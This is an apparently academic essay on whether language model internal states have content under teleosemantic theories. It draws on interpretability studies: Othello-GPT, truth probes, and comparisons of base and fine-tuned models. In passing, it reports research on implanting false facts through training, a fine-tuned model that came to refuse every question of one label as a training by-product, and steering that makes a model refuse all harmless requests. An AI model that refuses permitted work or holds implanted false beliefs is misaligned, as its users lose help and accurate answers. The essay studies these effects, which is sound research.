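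Later in 2023, Nanda and colleagues found that Othello-GPT encodes the board more simply than it had seemed. The model predicts moves for both players, and which moves are legal depends on whose turn it is. When the researchers looked for "mine", "yours" and "empty" instead of "black", "white" and "empty", they found that each corresponded to a direction in the space of possible activations. Shifting the activations along these directions, so that the model represented one of the opponent's discs as the current player's, changed the predicted moves as the rules require.

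These experiments provide most of what teleosemantics requires. The states carry information about the board, and the network uses it to predict moves. The states can also fail to meet a standard, since after an intervention they no longer match the position implied by the list of moves, and the network may predict an illegal move. The experiments don't directly show why training produced the states, because probes and interventions only examine the finished network. But the network's parameters started out random, and only success at prediction shaped them afterwards, so it's hard to think why such organised and useful states would be there unless they helped with prediction. In this respect the case for Othello-GPT is stronger than the case for fine-tuning, where a useful state may have existed beforehand.

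Lin and colleagues (2024) found that Othello-GPT works out its moves from the board partly with thousands of narrow rules, rather than a few general principles. This counts against the idea that training always finds the simplest solution, but it hardly affects the function of the board states, since a narrow rule still uses the information about the board. Vafa and colleagues (2024) devised stricter tests for games, logic puzzles and navigation, and found that networks that had passed the existing tests varied in how coherent their internal models were. Networks trained on routes through a city did poorly. So good predictions in a domain are not enough to establish that a network has states like Othello-GPT's in that domain.

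### Is an Othello board outside language?

According to Coelho Mollo and Millière, the accuracy of Othello-GPT's states depends on the actual state of the game, not just on patterns in the text. Goldstein and Levinstein treat the Othello-GPT study as good evidence of representation, but they remark that the rules of Othello are "essentially a kind of language" that makes some moves grammatical and others not.

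The Warsaw example suggests a way to decide this. In that example, we could change the fact without changing the text. We can't do that with Othello, because the starting position, the rules and the list of moves together determine the board's position. A computer could generate millions of games without a physical board, and the training would be the same. If two people were playing with real discs and one of them forgot to turn a disc over, the list of moves would not change, and neither would Othello-GPT's state.

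So the board position is outside language only in the sense that it isn't a word or a fact about which words occur together, and no token in the list states it. Whether the state fulfils its function still depends only on the list and the rules. Othello-GPT shows that predicting tokens can give states the function of tracking something the text never mentions. For a function to involve the world, the state would have to track something the text could be wrong about, and Othello-GPT doesn't show that predicting tokens can give states a function of that kind.

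Geography is a better test, because people can be wrong about where a city is. Gurnee and Tegmark (2024) trained probes to read the approximate coordinates of places from the activations of Llama 2, a family of language models. Chen and colleagues (2023) used the same kind of probe to change the activations of two other pre-trained models. When they pushed the activations for a city away from those that matched its real coordinates, the models became much worse at naming the city's country.

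Williams makes two criticisms of this experiment. Chen and colleagues counted an answer as a success if it was true, but the relevant measure for a model with only pre-training is how well it predicts text. They also tested only whether the activations match the map, and the activations may match the statistics of city names too, because people tend to mention neighbouring places together. Williams proposes altering a model's activations to fit the real-world facts more closely, separately altering them to fit the word statistics more closely, and comparing the effects on prediction. This requires cases where the facts and the statistics differ. For example, the capital of Australia is Canberra, but the city mentioned most often with "Australia" is probably Sydney. If fitting the real capitals more closely improved prediction more than fitting the word statistics did, this would be evidence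 that the model uses information about capitals to predict text.

In work from 2025, Ameisen, Lindsey and their colleagues traced the intermediate steps by which Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial chat model, gets from a prompt to an answer. They found that some of its internal features are active for the same concept in English, French and Chinese, with separate steps to produce the words of each language. Such a feature seems to track more than which words appear near one English word. But words for the same thing have similar neighbours in different languages, so the feature could still track a pattern common to all three. Developers had also fine-tuned this model before its release, so the results don't isolate what pre-training contributed.

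### Functions set up by a prompt

Coelho Mollo and Millière also suggest that a pre-trained model's states can gain new functions during use, without any change to the model's parameters. Such a model can often pick up a task from a few examples in its prompt, which is called in-context learning. They attribute this to learning to learn. Pre-training text contains many implicit tasks, from recalling facts to solving problems, so the model acquires general ways of working out what a new task requires. Von Oswald and colleagues (2024) found that transformers trained to predict sequences can develop a form of gradient descent, the method developers use to train them, within their own activations. Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that if the examples in a prompt come from a task about the world, this internal process should select activations that help the model do that task.

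Patel and Pavlick (2022) gave GPT-3 prompts that paired colour words with numerical codes for the amounts of red, green and blue. After examples of only reds, the model could also give roughly correct codes for blues. Coelho Mollo and Millière cite this as an example of a world-involving function, because whether an answer is correct depends on what the colours are like.

The prompt probably doesn't give the model's states a function here. A teleofunction explains why a state persists, and most activations in a single run of the network occur once and don't persist because of any success. If the model does perform gradient descent on the examples, some activations may be present because they fitted earlier examples, which would be at least weakly analogous to selection. But GPT-3 generalised from reds to blues because it already had states that reflect how colours are related. The examples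 let it match these states to a numerical scale. Any function of carrying information about colour would then come from pre-training.

The standard of success for in-context learning is also a problem. Patel and Pavlick also used rotated colour scales, to check that the model hadn't just memorised the usual codes. On a rotated scale, the correct code for navy blue is the one that fits the examples in the prompt, although navy blue itself hasn't changed. The standard that the prompt adds to the model's existing states is agreement with the prompt, which involves the world no more than agreement with the next token does. In-context learning has the weakest case of the three routes to content that Coelho Mollo and Millière describe.

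### Whether content would still need fine-tuning

If pre-training gives even a few states functions that involve the world, then fine-tuning isn't necessary for content. Coelho Mollo and Millière accept this, and they present their two arguments as complementary. They imagine a model that is only pre-trained but happens to end up with exactly the same parameters as a fully trained one. The two models would respond identically to any prompt, but on Coelho Mollo and Millière's view, the states that get their content from preference fine-tuning in the fully trained model would lack that content in the other.

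Fine-tuning could add most where writers get the facts wrong. On a web page that repeats the myth that the Great Wall is visible from the Moon, the myth is the correct continuation, but accurate judges would never prefer it. Their preferences could therefore favour a state that tracks what is visible from the Moon over one that tracks what people believe is visible, even where pre-training favoured the second. Most writers are right about capital cities, so accurate judges would mostly favour the same states as pre-training did, and fine-tuning would do little to change their functions.

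What the argument from fine-tuning must show therefore depends on what pre-training has already done. If pre-training had already given the state for size and distance the function of carrying that information, the state's content would not depend on fine-tuning. If pre-training had given it only a function that concerns text, fine-tuning would have to give an existing state a new function, and training would have to be a form of selection that can do this.

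## Is training by gradient descent the right kind of selection?

Developers train language models by gradient descent, which changes the parameters of one network in many small steps, each in the direction that most improves some measure of success. A network in training leaves no offspring, so whether training can give its states functions depends on which features of natural selection matter to function, and philosophers disagree about which ones do.

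### Reproduction, persistence and feedback

Karen Neander's definition, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes from a 1991 paper, is the strictest. Under it, an organ's function is whatever earlier organs of its type did that contributed to the fitness of the organism's ancestors and so caused natural selection to favour the genotype that produces such organs. A language model has no genotype, so none of its states has a function in this sense. But Neander offered the definition for physiology, which leaves open what gives other things their functions.

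Ruth Millikan's theory also covers cultural items such as phrases, but it still requires something like reproduction. An item has a direct function only if it belongs to a line of copies, and an effect of the earlier copies helps explain why the line continued. Learned traits are difficult for the theory because new synapses aren't inherited. Critics object that it can't give such traits functions, as Roloff reports in *The Indispensability of Relational, Adapted, and Derived Proper Functions*. Millikan answers that a mechanism with a direct function can give a derived function to whatever it produces as a means of performing that direct function. If natural selection favoured the brain's way of pruning synapses, a synapse that survives the pruning can have a derived function even though it isn't a copy of an earlier one.

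In *A generalized selected effects theory of function*, Garson (2016) drops the requirement of reproduction. On his theory, a trait's function is an activity that contributed to its differential reproduction or retention within a population. Neurons don't reproduce, but some outlast others because of their shape or connections, and Garson thinks this is enough to give them functions.

The difficulty is that many things outlast others. Kingsbury (2008), in *Learning and Selection*, describes a beach where waves wear away soft rocks faster than hard ones. The hard rocks remain because they are hard, but their hardness isn't for anything. Kingsbury calls this sorting, and reserves "selection" for repeated cycles of copying. Garson responds with a stricter account of populations. In his latest version, members of a population must be of the same type and affect one another's prospects by using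 common resources, as mice do when they compete for a food pellet. Rocks in a tumbler don't meet this requirement because, although they wear each other down, they don't use up anything that other rocks need.

Nicholas Shea's theory, on which Coelho Mollo and Millière also draw, gives functions to the outputs of whole systems and requires neither copying nor a population. The system must produce the output robustly, meaning in response to a range of inputs and in a range of circumstances. Something must also have stabilised the output, such as learning from feedback, in which the output's past consequences make the system more disposed to produce it. Someone who learns in an experiment that pressing a certain key earns points has a stabilised disposition to press it, whether or not points have any evolutionary value. An internal state gets its content by helping to explain how the system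 achieves such outputs.

### How each kind of training changes the parameters

A language model computes one number, called a logit, for each possible token. It turns the logits into probabilities by raising *e* to the power of each one and dividing each result by their sum, so a higher logit means a higher probability.

Pre-training reduces a quantity called the cross-entropy loss. For one token, the loss is

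*L* = −log *p*(*w* | *c*)

where *c* is the text so far, *w* is the token that actually comes next, and *p*(*w* | *c*) is the probability that the model gave to *w*. Up to a constant factor, this is the number of bits needed to store the token. Each step changes the parameters, which together go by the symbol θ, by

Δθ = −η ∇*L*

Here η is the step size, and the gradient ∇*L* is how fast the loss rises as each parameter increases. The update pushes the actual token's logit up in proportion to 1 − *p*, and every other token's logit down in proportion to that token's probability.

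This kind of training selects changes to the parameters solely by whether they made the actual tokens in the text more probable. The model also assigns probability to alternative tokens, but it never writes them, so they have no consequences. Suppose that 70 per cent of the pages that raise the question of the Great Wall correct the myth and 30 per cent repeat it, in contexts that are otherwise the same. Training then moves the probability of the correction towards 0.7, and the model retains both answers. Both can still have functions, because natural selection can also hold a trait at a fixed frequency. Garson gives the example of the ruff, a wading bird in which about 1 per cent of the males mimic females.

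In reinforcement learning, the model writes a response *y* to a prompt, and the policy gradient changes the parameters by

Δθ = η *A* ∇log π(*y*)

A = *r*(*y*) − β log[π(*y*)/π₀(*y*)] − *b*

Here π(*y*) is the probability that the model gives to the whole response *y*, and ∇log π(*y*) is the direction in which to move the parameters to make that response more probable. The advantage *A* determines how far to move them and whether to move forwards or backwards. It is the reward *r*(*y*), minus a penalty for drift, minus *b*. β sets the strength of the penalty, which lowers the advantage if π(*y*) has risen above π₀(*y*), the probability that the copy from before reinforcement learning gives to the same response. The term *b* is the average of reward minus penalty over the model's responses to that prompt, so a response gains probability only if it does better than average. The reward and the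 penalty therefore sort variation in the model's own behaviour.

Direct preference optimisation uses a stored pair, with a preferred response *a* and a rejected response *b*:

Δθ = η β σ(−*m*) [∇log π(*a*) − ∇log π(*b*)]

*m* = β log[π(*a*)/π₀(*a*)] − β log[π(*b*)/π₀(*b*)]

The bracket in the first line moves the parameters towards the preferred response and away from the rejected one. The margin *m* measures how far training has moved the two probabilities apart, compared with the starting model. The function σ(*u*) = 1/(1 + *e*⁻ᵘ) turns the margin into a weight between 0 and 1. The weight is one half at the start, when the margin is zero, and shrinks towards zero as the margin grows. The dataset contains the varying responses, and the recorded preference determines which of them training favours.

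### The replicator equation

A small example lets us compare training directly with evolution. Suppose a model gives only two answers to the question about the Great Wall. It gives the accurate answer with probability *p*, and the reward for that answer is higher by *d*. Suppose also that there is no penalty, the step size is 1, and a single logit *z* controls the probability, so that *p* = σ(*z*).

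When *z* increases, *p* increases at the rate *p*(1 − *p*), and the average reward increases *d* times as fast as *p*. The slope of the average reward with respect to *z* is therefore *p*(1 − *p*)*d*, and gradient ascent moves *z* at this rate. Since *p* moves *p*(1 − *p*) times as fast as *z*, the probability of the accurate answer changes at the rate

d*p*/d*t* = [*p*(1 − *p*)]²*d*

If *p* = 0.5 and *d* = 1, the rate is 0.25 squared, or 0.0625.

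A variant called the natural gradient measures the size of a step by how much it changes the probabilities, rather than by how much it changes *z*. In this example, that means dividing the slope by *p*(1 − *p*). The logit then moves at the rate *d*, and the probability changes at the rate

d*p*/d*t* = *p*(1 − *p*)*d*

which is 0.25 for the same values.

The second result is the replicator equation of evolutionary theory. *Neural Replicator Dynamics* (Hennes, Morrill and colleagues, 2019) gives it in a form where a type's share of a population grows at a rate equal to that share multiplied by the difference between the type's payoff and the average payoff. If the accurate answer is a type with share *p*, its reward exceeds the average by (1 − *p*)*d*, so its share grows at the rate *p*(1 − *p*)*d*.

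The fourfold difference between 0.0625 and 0.25 is unimportant in itself, since a larger step size would remove it. Hennes and colleagues use a separate logit for each answer, which doubles the first figure to 0.125 and leaves the second unchanged. The difference matters more when the accurate answer is rare. If *p* = 0.01, the replicator rate is 0.0099, but the plain gradient's rate is about 0.0001, a hundred times lower.

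Hennes and colleagues demonstrated the effect with a game of matching pennies in which the opponent plays heads for the first 40 per cent of the rounds and tails for the rest. By the switch, the plain gradient has made tails so improbable that it is slow to bring tails back. When the researchers added a third move that always loses, the plain gradient's shortfall from the best fixed move grew in proportion to the length of the game. The shortfall stayed constant for Hedge, a step-by-step relative of the replicator equation. A language model may face a similar change when fine-tuning begins. If pre-training has made a popular myth much more probable than the truth, the plain gradient will be slow to reverse this.

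### What the equation leaves out

The match is fairly close. Probabilities can stand for the shares of types in a population, and *Evolution of Societies via Reinforcement Learning* (2024) credits this correspondence to Bloembergen and colleagues. In the example, the accurate answer becomes more common because it gets more reward than the alternative. This is the differential success that every theory of selected effects requires.

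But the equation describes only how shares change, not the process that changes them. In a population of birds, shares change because some birds leave more offspring, whereas in a language model they change because the network computes different probabilities after its parameters change. Bayes' rule has the same form as a step-by-step version of the replicator equation, since it multiplies the probability of each hypothesis by how well that hypothesis predicted the evidence, relative to the average. Yet nobody concludes from this that a hypothesis in a statistician's calculation has a function.

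The match is also exact only for the natural gradient, which usually takes too much computation to calculate in full for a network with billions of parameters. Under the replicator equation, two types with the same payoff keep the same ratio to each other. Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026), in *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, prove that this isn't true of the plain gradient. In their simplified model, training adjusts only the weights of several fixed ways of responding. If two of these earn the same highest reward but one starts with more weight, the ratio of its weight to the other's grows. Its head start then partly explains its success, but that part of the explanation doesn't give it a function.

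Finally, the types in the example are answers, but the argument from fine-tuning is about the states inside the model that help produce them. Even if training selects answers in the full sense, a further step is needed to show that the same is true of the states.

### Adjustment without copying

One objection is that training adjusts weights and never copies them. Kingsbury proposes three necessary conditions for one thing to be a copy or descendant of another: they share properties, the first causes the second to exist, and the second would lack some of the shared properties if the first had lacked them. The parameters after a training step meet all three conditions in relation to the parameters before it. But Kingsbury notes that this week's food also meets them in relation to last week's, if last week's meals gave someone the energy to get more, so the conditions are not sufficient. Also,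 a single network that changes step by step has only one successor at a time, so no version of it leaves more descendants than another.

The model's responses are a better candidate. Kingsbury thinks that operant conditioning may well be a selection process. A pigeon in a box scratches the floor, pecks at various things and occasionally hits a button that releases food. Button-pecking becomes more frequent and the other behaviours less so. An earlier peck doesn't produce a later one, since both come from a state of the pigeon, but this doesn't rule out selection. A mother's heart doesn't directly produce her child's heart either, and hearts are the standard example of things with functions. If the pigeon's behaviour is selected, it is hard to see why the same would not be true of the responses of a model that writes several answers and comes to write the rewarded ones more often.

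Requiring copying also doesn't rule out some things that seem to lack functions. Garson cites Bedau's argument that clay crystals can undergo a form of natural selection, and Schaffner's example of a machine that happens to duplicate smooth ball bearings more often than rough ones. Both cases involve copying, yet it would be odd to call a crystal defective because it fails to split. If reproduction alone doesn't separate things with functions from things without them, its absence is a weaker reason to deny that training produces functions.

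Garson's own theory requires a population, and the states inside a network may form one. Suppose two states both raise the logit of the accurate answer. Reinforcement learning strengthens the influence of each at a rate proportional to *p*(1 − *p*)*d*. Once the first state has raised *p* from 0.5 to 0.99, the rate falls to about a twenty-fifth of its earlier value, and the second state can gain little more influence. Developers often also shrink all the weights slightly at every step, in which case a state that stops gaining influence will slowly lose it. The two states in effect compete for the remaining room for improvement. This extends what Garson means by a resource, and he might not accept it. But it distinguishes a network from the rocks on the beach, where one rock's gain takes nothing from another.

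Millikan could instead derive the functions of a model's states from the function of the training algorithm. The algorithm's function would then come from its designers' intentions, which raises the question of whether such a function can explain content. Shea's theory avoids this question, because feedback can stabilise an output whether or not the learning mechanism has a function of its own. It therefore gives the clearest support to the claim that training is the right kind of selection, provided the training involves feedback on what the model does.

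### Responses that the model didn't write

Reinforcement learning meets this proviso, since the model writes a response and the score changes what it is likely to write later. Pre-training is closer to another of Kingsbury's examples, someone who reads in a book that Paris is the capital of France. Kingsbury denies that this is selection, because the reader doesn't try out several beliefs and keep the one that works. The training text similarly gives the model the right token.

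Direct preference optimisation falls between these cases. Sometimes the model wrote the stored responses itself before training began. Those responses had consequences, although the model soon changes and may no longer be likely to write them. In much of Olmo 3's training, both responses came from other models. This is like a child watching two other children and copying the one who gets praise. Shea doesn't count learning by watching others as learning from feedback unless the learner also receives some reward for the result. So direct preference optimisation, which Coelho Mollo and Millière chose for their main example, fits Shea's condition less well than the older method of reinforcement learning does.

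This matters less for the internal states than for the responses. To compute π(*a*) and π(*b*), the training program runs the current model on both texts, whoever wrote them. The states that become active affect the probabilities, and the update strengthens or weakens the states' influence depending on that effect. Training on fixed pairs may therefore qualify as the right kind of selection on a theory like Garson's, which concerns what happens to the states.

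The two methods also differ in what they can select. A model can earn a reward only for a response it writes. If the accurate answer has a probability of 0.01 and the model writes eight responses, the chance that at least one is accurate is about 8 per cent. A stored pair contains the accurate answer every time, however low a probability the model gives it. Sampling also affects the comparison with evolution, as Morrill, Bowling and colleagues (2022) explain in *Interpolating Between Softmax Policy Gradient and Neural Replicator Dynamics*. In the plain gradient, the correction for how often the model samples a response cancels out, so a rare response gets no extra weight when it appears. An update modelled on the replicator equation does give it extra weight, which makes training noisier.

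On the other hand, training on a stored pair controls only the relative probability of its two responses. It can make both less probable, as long as the rejected one falls faster, and the lost probability then goes to responses that no judge has ranked. In reinforcement learning, the model would have to generate those responses as it came to favour them, and each would be scored. Training is therefore most like selection when the model keeps producing new responses and they keep being checked.

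### States that come along with the right answer

A reward applies to a whole response, so in the policy gradient the same number *A* multiplies the update for every token, including tokens that did not affect the score. A state might therefore gain influence because it often occurs in accurate responses, even though it does nothing to make them accurate.

The replicator equation gives the size of this effect. Suppose that half of a model's responses are accurate and get a reward of 1, and the rest get 0. Suppose also that 80 per cent of the accurate responses begin with "Good question", but only 40 per cent of the inaccurate ones do. The phrase then occurs in 60 per cent of all responses. Responses with the phrase get an average reward of two thirds, compared with one half overall, so their share grows at a rate of 0.6 × (2/3 − 1/2) = 0.1. The share of accurate responses grows at a rate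 of 0.25. If the phrase were equally common in accurate and inaccurate responses, its share would not change.

The phrase in this example is a by-product of selection, like the thumping of the heart. It spreads, but not because of any effect it has. By-products are common in evolution and don't stop hearts from having functions. The objection is therefore that a state's survival is poor evidence that it has a function, which doesn't rule out training giving some states functions.

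Barzdukas and colleagues produced a clear case of a by-product. They fine-tuned a small model, Gemma 3 1B, on two ways of answering multiple-choice questions. "Alice" answered correctly when a question was labelled A and refused when it was labelled B, and "Bob" did the reverse. The same questions appeared under both labels. After fine-tuning, the model began its responses as Alice or as Bob about equally often. The researchers then used reinforcement learning on questions labelled A alone, rewarding only correct answers. The model came to answer almost always as Alice. Its accuracy on questions labelled A rose from 40 to 63 per cent, while accuracy on those labelled B fell from 40 per cent to zero.

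No reward ever depended on the refusals on label B, because the training included no questions with that label, yet they became universal. They spread because they belonged to the same way of responding as correct answers on label A. The opening words "I am Alice", by contrast, did contribute to the reward, though it didn't depend on them directly. When the researchers supplied these words, the model went on to answer questions with label A correctly, and when they supplied "I am Bob", it refused. A similar intervention on an internal state could help to tell whether training favoured that state for what it does.

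Gradient descent does discriminate more finely than selection among whole organisms. A gene with no effect can spread because it sits next to a useful one on a chromosome. The gradient is computed separately for each parameter, and it is zero if small changes to that parameter don't affect the probability of the response. This still doesn't establish a function, because a parameter can help to produce an accurate response without helping to make it accurate, as the parameters behind "Good question" do. Varied training questions do more to separate these two kinds of contribution. A state that carries information about size and distance helps with the questions about the Great Wall, the lighthouse and the bacterium, while a habit that accompanies accuracy on one question may accompany error on another. If the training questions don't separate the habit from accuracy, as in the experiment with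 Alice and Bob, the habit remains as a by-product.

### Maintaining a state that already exists

The remaining objection is that fine-tuning may not explain how the model came to have its states, since pre-training may already have produced them. The modern-history theory of functions, which Peter Godfrey-Smith defended in 1994, doesn't require it to. On this theory, a trait's function depends on recent selection, which may explain why the trait is still there rather than how it first arose. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Neander and Rosenberg suggest applying this idea by tracing a trait's line of descent and dividing it wherever selection for some effect starts or stops. For a language model, the end of pre-training is a natural place to divide the history. The model's states persisted during pre-training because they helped to predict text, but afterwards they may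 persist because they help to give accurate answers.

The older function need not disappear at once. Garson accepts that different selection processes can give one trait conflicting functions. For instance, the brain's reward system may have an evolved function of pursuing food and sex and a learned function of pursuing cocaine. Similarly, a state might have the functions of helping to predict what people write and of carrying information about the facts, and these could conflict on the subject of the Great Wall.

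Recent selection must still have some effect, however. When every member of a species has a trait, selection can maintain it by removing harmful mutations as they arise. In fine-tuning, updates for other prompts may act like mutations. Training on letters of condolence, for example, may alter weights that the state for size and distance depends on. If answers about visibility then become less accurate, and the lower rewards lead to updates that restore the state, the state's contribution to accuracy helps explain why it persists.

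The state might also persist for reasons unrelated to accuracy. Perhaps no update disturbs it. According to the encyclopedia, Schwartz suggests that a trait can keep its function through a period without variation if it remains useful, but this would preserve the function from pre-training rather than supply a new one. The penalty for drift might also protect the state. Suppose that a model gives the accurate answer with a probability of 0.99 before reinforcement learning, and that both answers receive the same reward. The penalty pulls the probability back towards 0.99 whenever it moves away. The model then keeps giving the accurate answer because the earlier model gave it, and would have kept giving an inaccurate answer for the same reason.

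This complicates Coelho Mollo and Millière's claim that even brief fine-tuning would begin to give functions to the states of a model that acquired its parameters by chance. If the model already gave accurate answers with a probability close to 1, then *p*(1 − *p*)*d* would be close to zero, and the reward would change almost nothing. On the modern-history theory, the model's states would begin to acquire functions only once something disturbed them and the reward helped restore them.

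Fine-tuning can also leave a state unchanged but strengthen its influence on the answer. The connection between the state and the output is then new, and if it grew stronger because the state's information made answers accurate, its history of selection lies in fine-tuning itself. One could test this by repeating the training without the reward for accuracy and keeping everything else the same. If the state had the same influence in both runs, fine-tuning would not have given it a new function. If it had more influence when training rewarded accuracy, the argument would have the kind of history it needs, at least for models in which fine-tuning changes such connections.

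## What does preference fine-tuning change inside a model?

Preference fine-tuning could build new states that track facts, carrying information that no state of the base model carried. It could give existing fact-tracking states a new role by changing how strongly they influence the model's answers. Or it could change only how the model expresses its answers, for instance by making it more polite or more likely to refuse.

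Suppose researchers find a state for size and distance in a fine-tuned model. If the base model has no such state, fine-tuning built it. If the base model has the state, but removing it harms the fine-tuned model's answers about the Great Wall much more than the base model's, fine-tuning gave it a new role. If removing it harms both models' answers equally and only the tone of the answers differs, fine-tuning changed only how the model expresses its answers. The state's functions would then come from pre-training, unless fine-tuning maintained the state.

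### Reading a state and changing it

Researchers read information from a network's activations with a probe, as they did with the board positions in Othello-GPT. Probes for truth are usually linear, which means that they look for a single direction in the space of activations. One simple method is to run the model on many true and false statements and compute

*t* = *m*(true) − *m*(false)

where *m*(true) is the average activation for the true statements and *m*(false) is the average for the false ones. To classify a new statement, the probe measures how far its activation lies along the direction *t*. Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark used such probes in *The Geometry of Truth* (2023) and found directions that separated true from false statements across different subjects. A common score for a probe, called AUROC, is the probability that it ranks a random true statement above a random false one.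 Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect probe scores 1.

A good score shows that the activations carry the information, but the model may not use it. A doctor can measure heart rate by listening to the heartbeat, but the body doesn't use that sound to control the heart. A direction might separate true from false statements as a side effect of other processing, with no later layer depending on it. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, therefore require a belief-like representation to be accurate, coherent, uniform across subjects and used to guide the model's output. Teleosemantics also requires that a representation be used.

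To test whether a model uses the information in its activations, researchers intervene on them and observe how the output changes. They can copy an activation from one run of the model into another (patching), add a direction to the activations (steering) or remove one (ablation).

Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, found a direction in a Llama model that separated true from false statements in every domain they tested, and other directions that worked in only one domain. They then steered the model along these directions while it answered 1,024 factual questions. Most of the narrow directions slightly raised the probability of the correct answer relative to an incorrect one, but the general direction slightly lowered it. The direction that let researchers distinguish true from false statements in every domain may therefore play no part in making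 the model's answers accurate.

Interventions also have limits. If adding a direction changes the answer, the state can influence the answer, but it may have much less influence when the model runs without the intervention.

### Truth, wording and common belief

A direction can separate true from false statements by tracking something that is only correlated with truth. Herrmann and Levinstein tested probes that other researchers had trained on statements without negation, such as "Paris is the capital of France". On one dataset of common facts, the probes' accuracy fell from over 80 per cent to between 40 and 60 per cent when the data included negated statements.

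What a truth probe detects depends heavily on the layer it is trained on. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (Poulis, Crovella and Terzi, 2026) trained probes at every layer of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, using sentences that place a city in a country. In layers 4 to 10, the probes classified these sentences almost perfectly but got nearly all the negated ones backwards, classifying "The city of Paris is not in Australia" as false. We would expect this from a state that tracks whether a city and a country go together, rather than whether the sentence is true. In the middle layers, the same kind of probe worked on both. Truth directions for arithmetic, and for statements that require counting several cities, appeared only in later layers.

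The directions from suitable layers don't depend on wording alone. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) compares Marks and Tegmark's probes with a classifier that received only the words of each statement. After training on sentences about cities, the classifier scored 0.50 on negated sentences about Spanish translations, no better than chance, while the probes scored 0.96 and 0.99 on two Llama models.

Common belief is harder to rule out. Probes need training statements whose truth is beyond dispute, and Herrmann and Levinstein point out that among such statements, the true ones are also the ones that most Westerners believe and that are easy to verify online. Some evidence suggests that models do distinguish truth from belief. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) reports that a direction for what people of a past era believed is nearly perpendicular to the truth direction.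 But people today hold different beliefs, so the truth direction could still track what well-informed people now write.

Training on false text can also change what the probes detect. In *Believe It or Not* (2025), researchers implanted false facts in a 70-billion-parameter Llama model through further training. Standard truth probes then treated the implanted claims much like genuine knowledge, although stricter probes picked out most of the false ones. This result is compatible with the direction having the function of tracking either text or the world, because a state with the function of carrying information about the world would also go wrong if the model learned from false documents, just as a person's belief would.

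### The truth direction before and after fine-tuning

*How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2025) is the most detailed comparison of base and fine-tuned models. It compares the base versions of Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B with versions that had only supervised fine-tuning and "Instruct" versions that had gone through every stage of post-training.

The researchers used patching to find where each model stores facts. They gave the model a false statement, such as "The city of Seattle is in France", and replaced one activation at a time with the corresponding activation from a true statement, "The city of Paris is in France". If replacing an activation switched the model's answer from "FALSE" to "TRUE", that activation carried some of the relevant information. In Llama, the maps of important locations for the base and Instruct models correlated above 0.98 on all seven datasets.

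Du and colleagues next patched activations from one model into another. Activations from the base model almost always worked in the fine-tuned models, but patching in the other direction often failed. They conclude that post-training keeps the old representations of knowledge and develops new ones. This is the best evidence that fine-tuning builds new states, though it doesn't show that the fine-tuned models track facts that the base model didn't. The fine-tuned models may encode the same facts in a form that the base model's later layers can't use.

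The truth direction also persisted after fine-tuning. On statements about cities, a probe trained on the base model classified the Instruct model's activations with 95.9 per cent accuracy, compared with 94.7 per cent for a probe trained on the Instruct model itself. On the other five datasets, the two probes' accuracies were within four percentage points of each other. When used for steering, the base model's direction shifted the Instruct model's answers between "TRUE" and "FALSE" about as effectively as the Instruct model's own direction did.

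Post-training changed the direction for refusing requests more than it changed the truth direction. When Du and colleagues added the Instruct model's own refusal direction to its activations, it refused every harmless request in their sample, but it refused only 8 per cent when they added the base model's refusal direction. The stability of the truth direction is more informative because post-training can change a direction substantially.

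Their figures are also some evidence that fine-tuning strengthened some of the information. For statements about cities, the base model's probe was 81.1 per cent accurate on the base model's own activations and 95.9 per cent accurate on the Instruct model's. The fine-tuned model seems to separate true from false statements about cities more cleanly along a direction that already existed. The same probe was 85.3 per cent accurate on the supervised model, but this doesn't show that preference fine-tuning caused the rest of the improvement, because a different developer trained the supervised model on different data.

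The direction that Du and colleagues found may partly reflect which word the model was about to write, because they read the activations at the end of a prompt, just before the model wrote "TRUE" or "FALSE". Adding such a direction would naturally change the word. So fine-tuning might have preserved a state for giving a verdict as well as a state for the fact itself.

A truth direction can survive other kinds of fine-tuning as well. *Social Priors* (2026) reports that a direction found in the original Qwen3-32B still separated true from false statements in 15 models fine-tuned for other purposes, with scores between 0.94 and 1.00. A truth direction can therefore survive without any reward for accuracy.

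### How far the weights move

Preference fine-tuning also leaves most of a model's parameters almost unchanged. Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models*, compared published models before and after reinforcement learning or a preference method such as DPO. Between 68.5 and 96 per cent of the parameters stayed the same, counting changes of up to 0.00001 as no change. Supervised fine-tuning left only 6 to 15 per cent the same.

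Two of the comparisons isolate the preference stage because they compare the same model immediately before and after DPO. DPO left 81.4 per cent of the parameters unchanged in the Tulu 3 model with 8 billion parameters, and 95.2 per cent in the version with 70 billion. The weights that changed were spread across nearly every layer. When Mukherjee and colleagues repeated a DPO run and updated only the weights that had changed the first time, they got almost exactly the same model. They think so few weights change mainly because the training responses are already close to what the model would write.

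These figures don't measure how much the internal states changed. An activation in a late layer depends on weights in all the layers before it, so changing a fifth of the weights could alter that activation a lot or hardly at all.

Unchanged weights are also relevant to whether fine-tuning maintains old states. In a run with PRIME, a reinforcement learning method that rewards solution steps as well as the result, about 72 per cent of the weights never received an update, about 20 per cent changed, and another 8 per cent received updates that cancelled out. If training disturbed a useful state and the reward then restored it, some updates would cancel out. But random variation between batches of training data would also push weights up and down, so cancellation alone isn't evidence of maintenance.

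An older experiment shows how small changes to the weights can produce a large change in behaviour. Lee, Bai and colleagues (*A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, 2024) used DPO to make GPT-2 medium, a small model from 2019, less likely to write insults and obscenities. They first located vectors in the network's weights that made such words more probable. On prompts chosen to elicit toxic text, DPO lowered the model's average toxicity score from 0.453 to 0.208, yet the vectors hardly changed. Many small changes to other weights had shifted the activations so that they triggered the vectors less often. When the researchers reactivated the vectors, the toxic output returned.

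The GPT-2 vectors concern offensive words, not facts, so the experiment is only an analogy for states that track the world. It does show that a preference method can leave a component intact but change the conditions under which it has an effect.

### Changes in what a signal does

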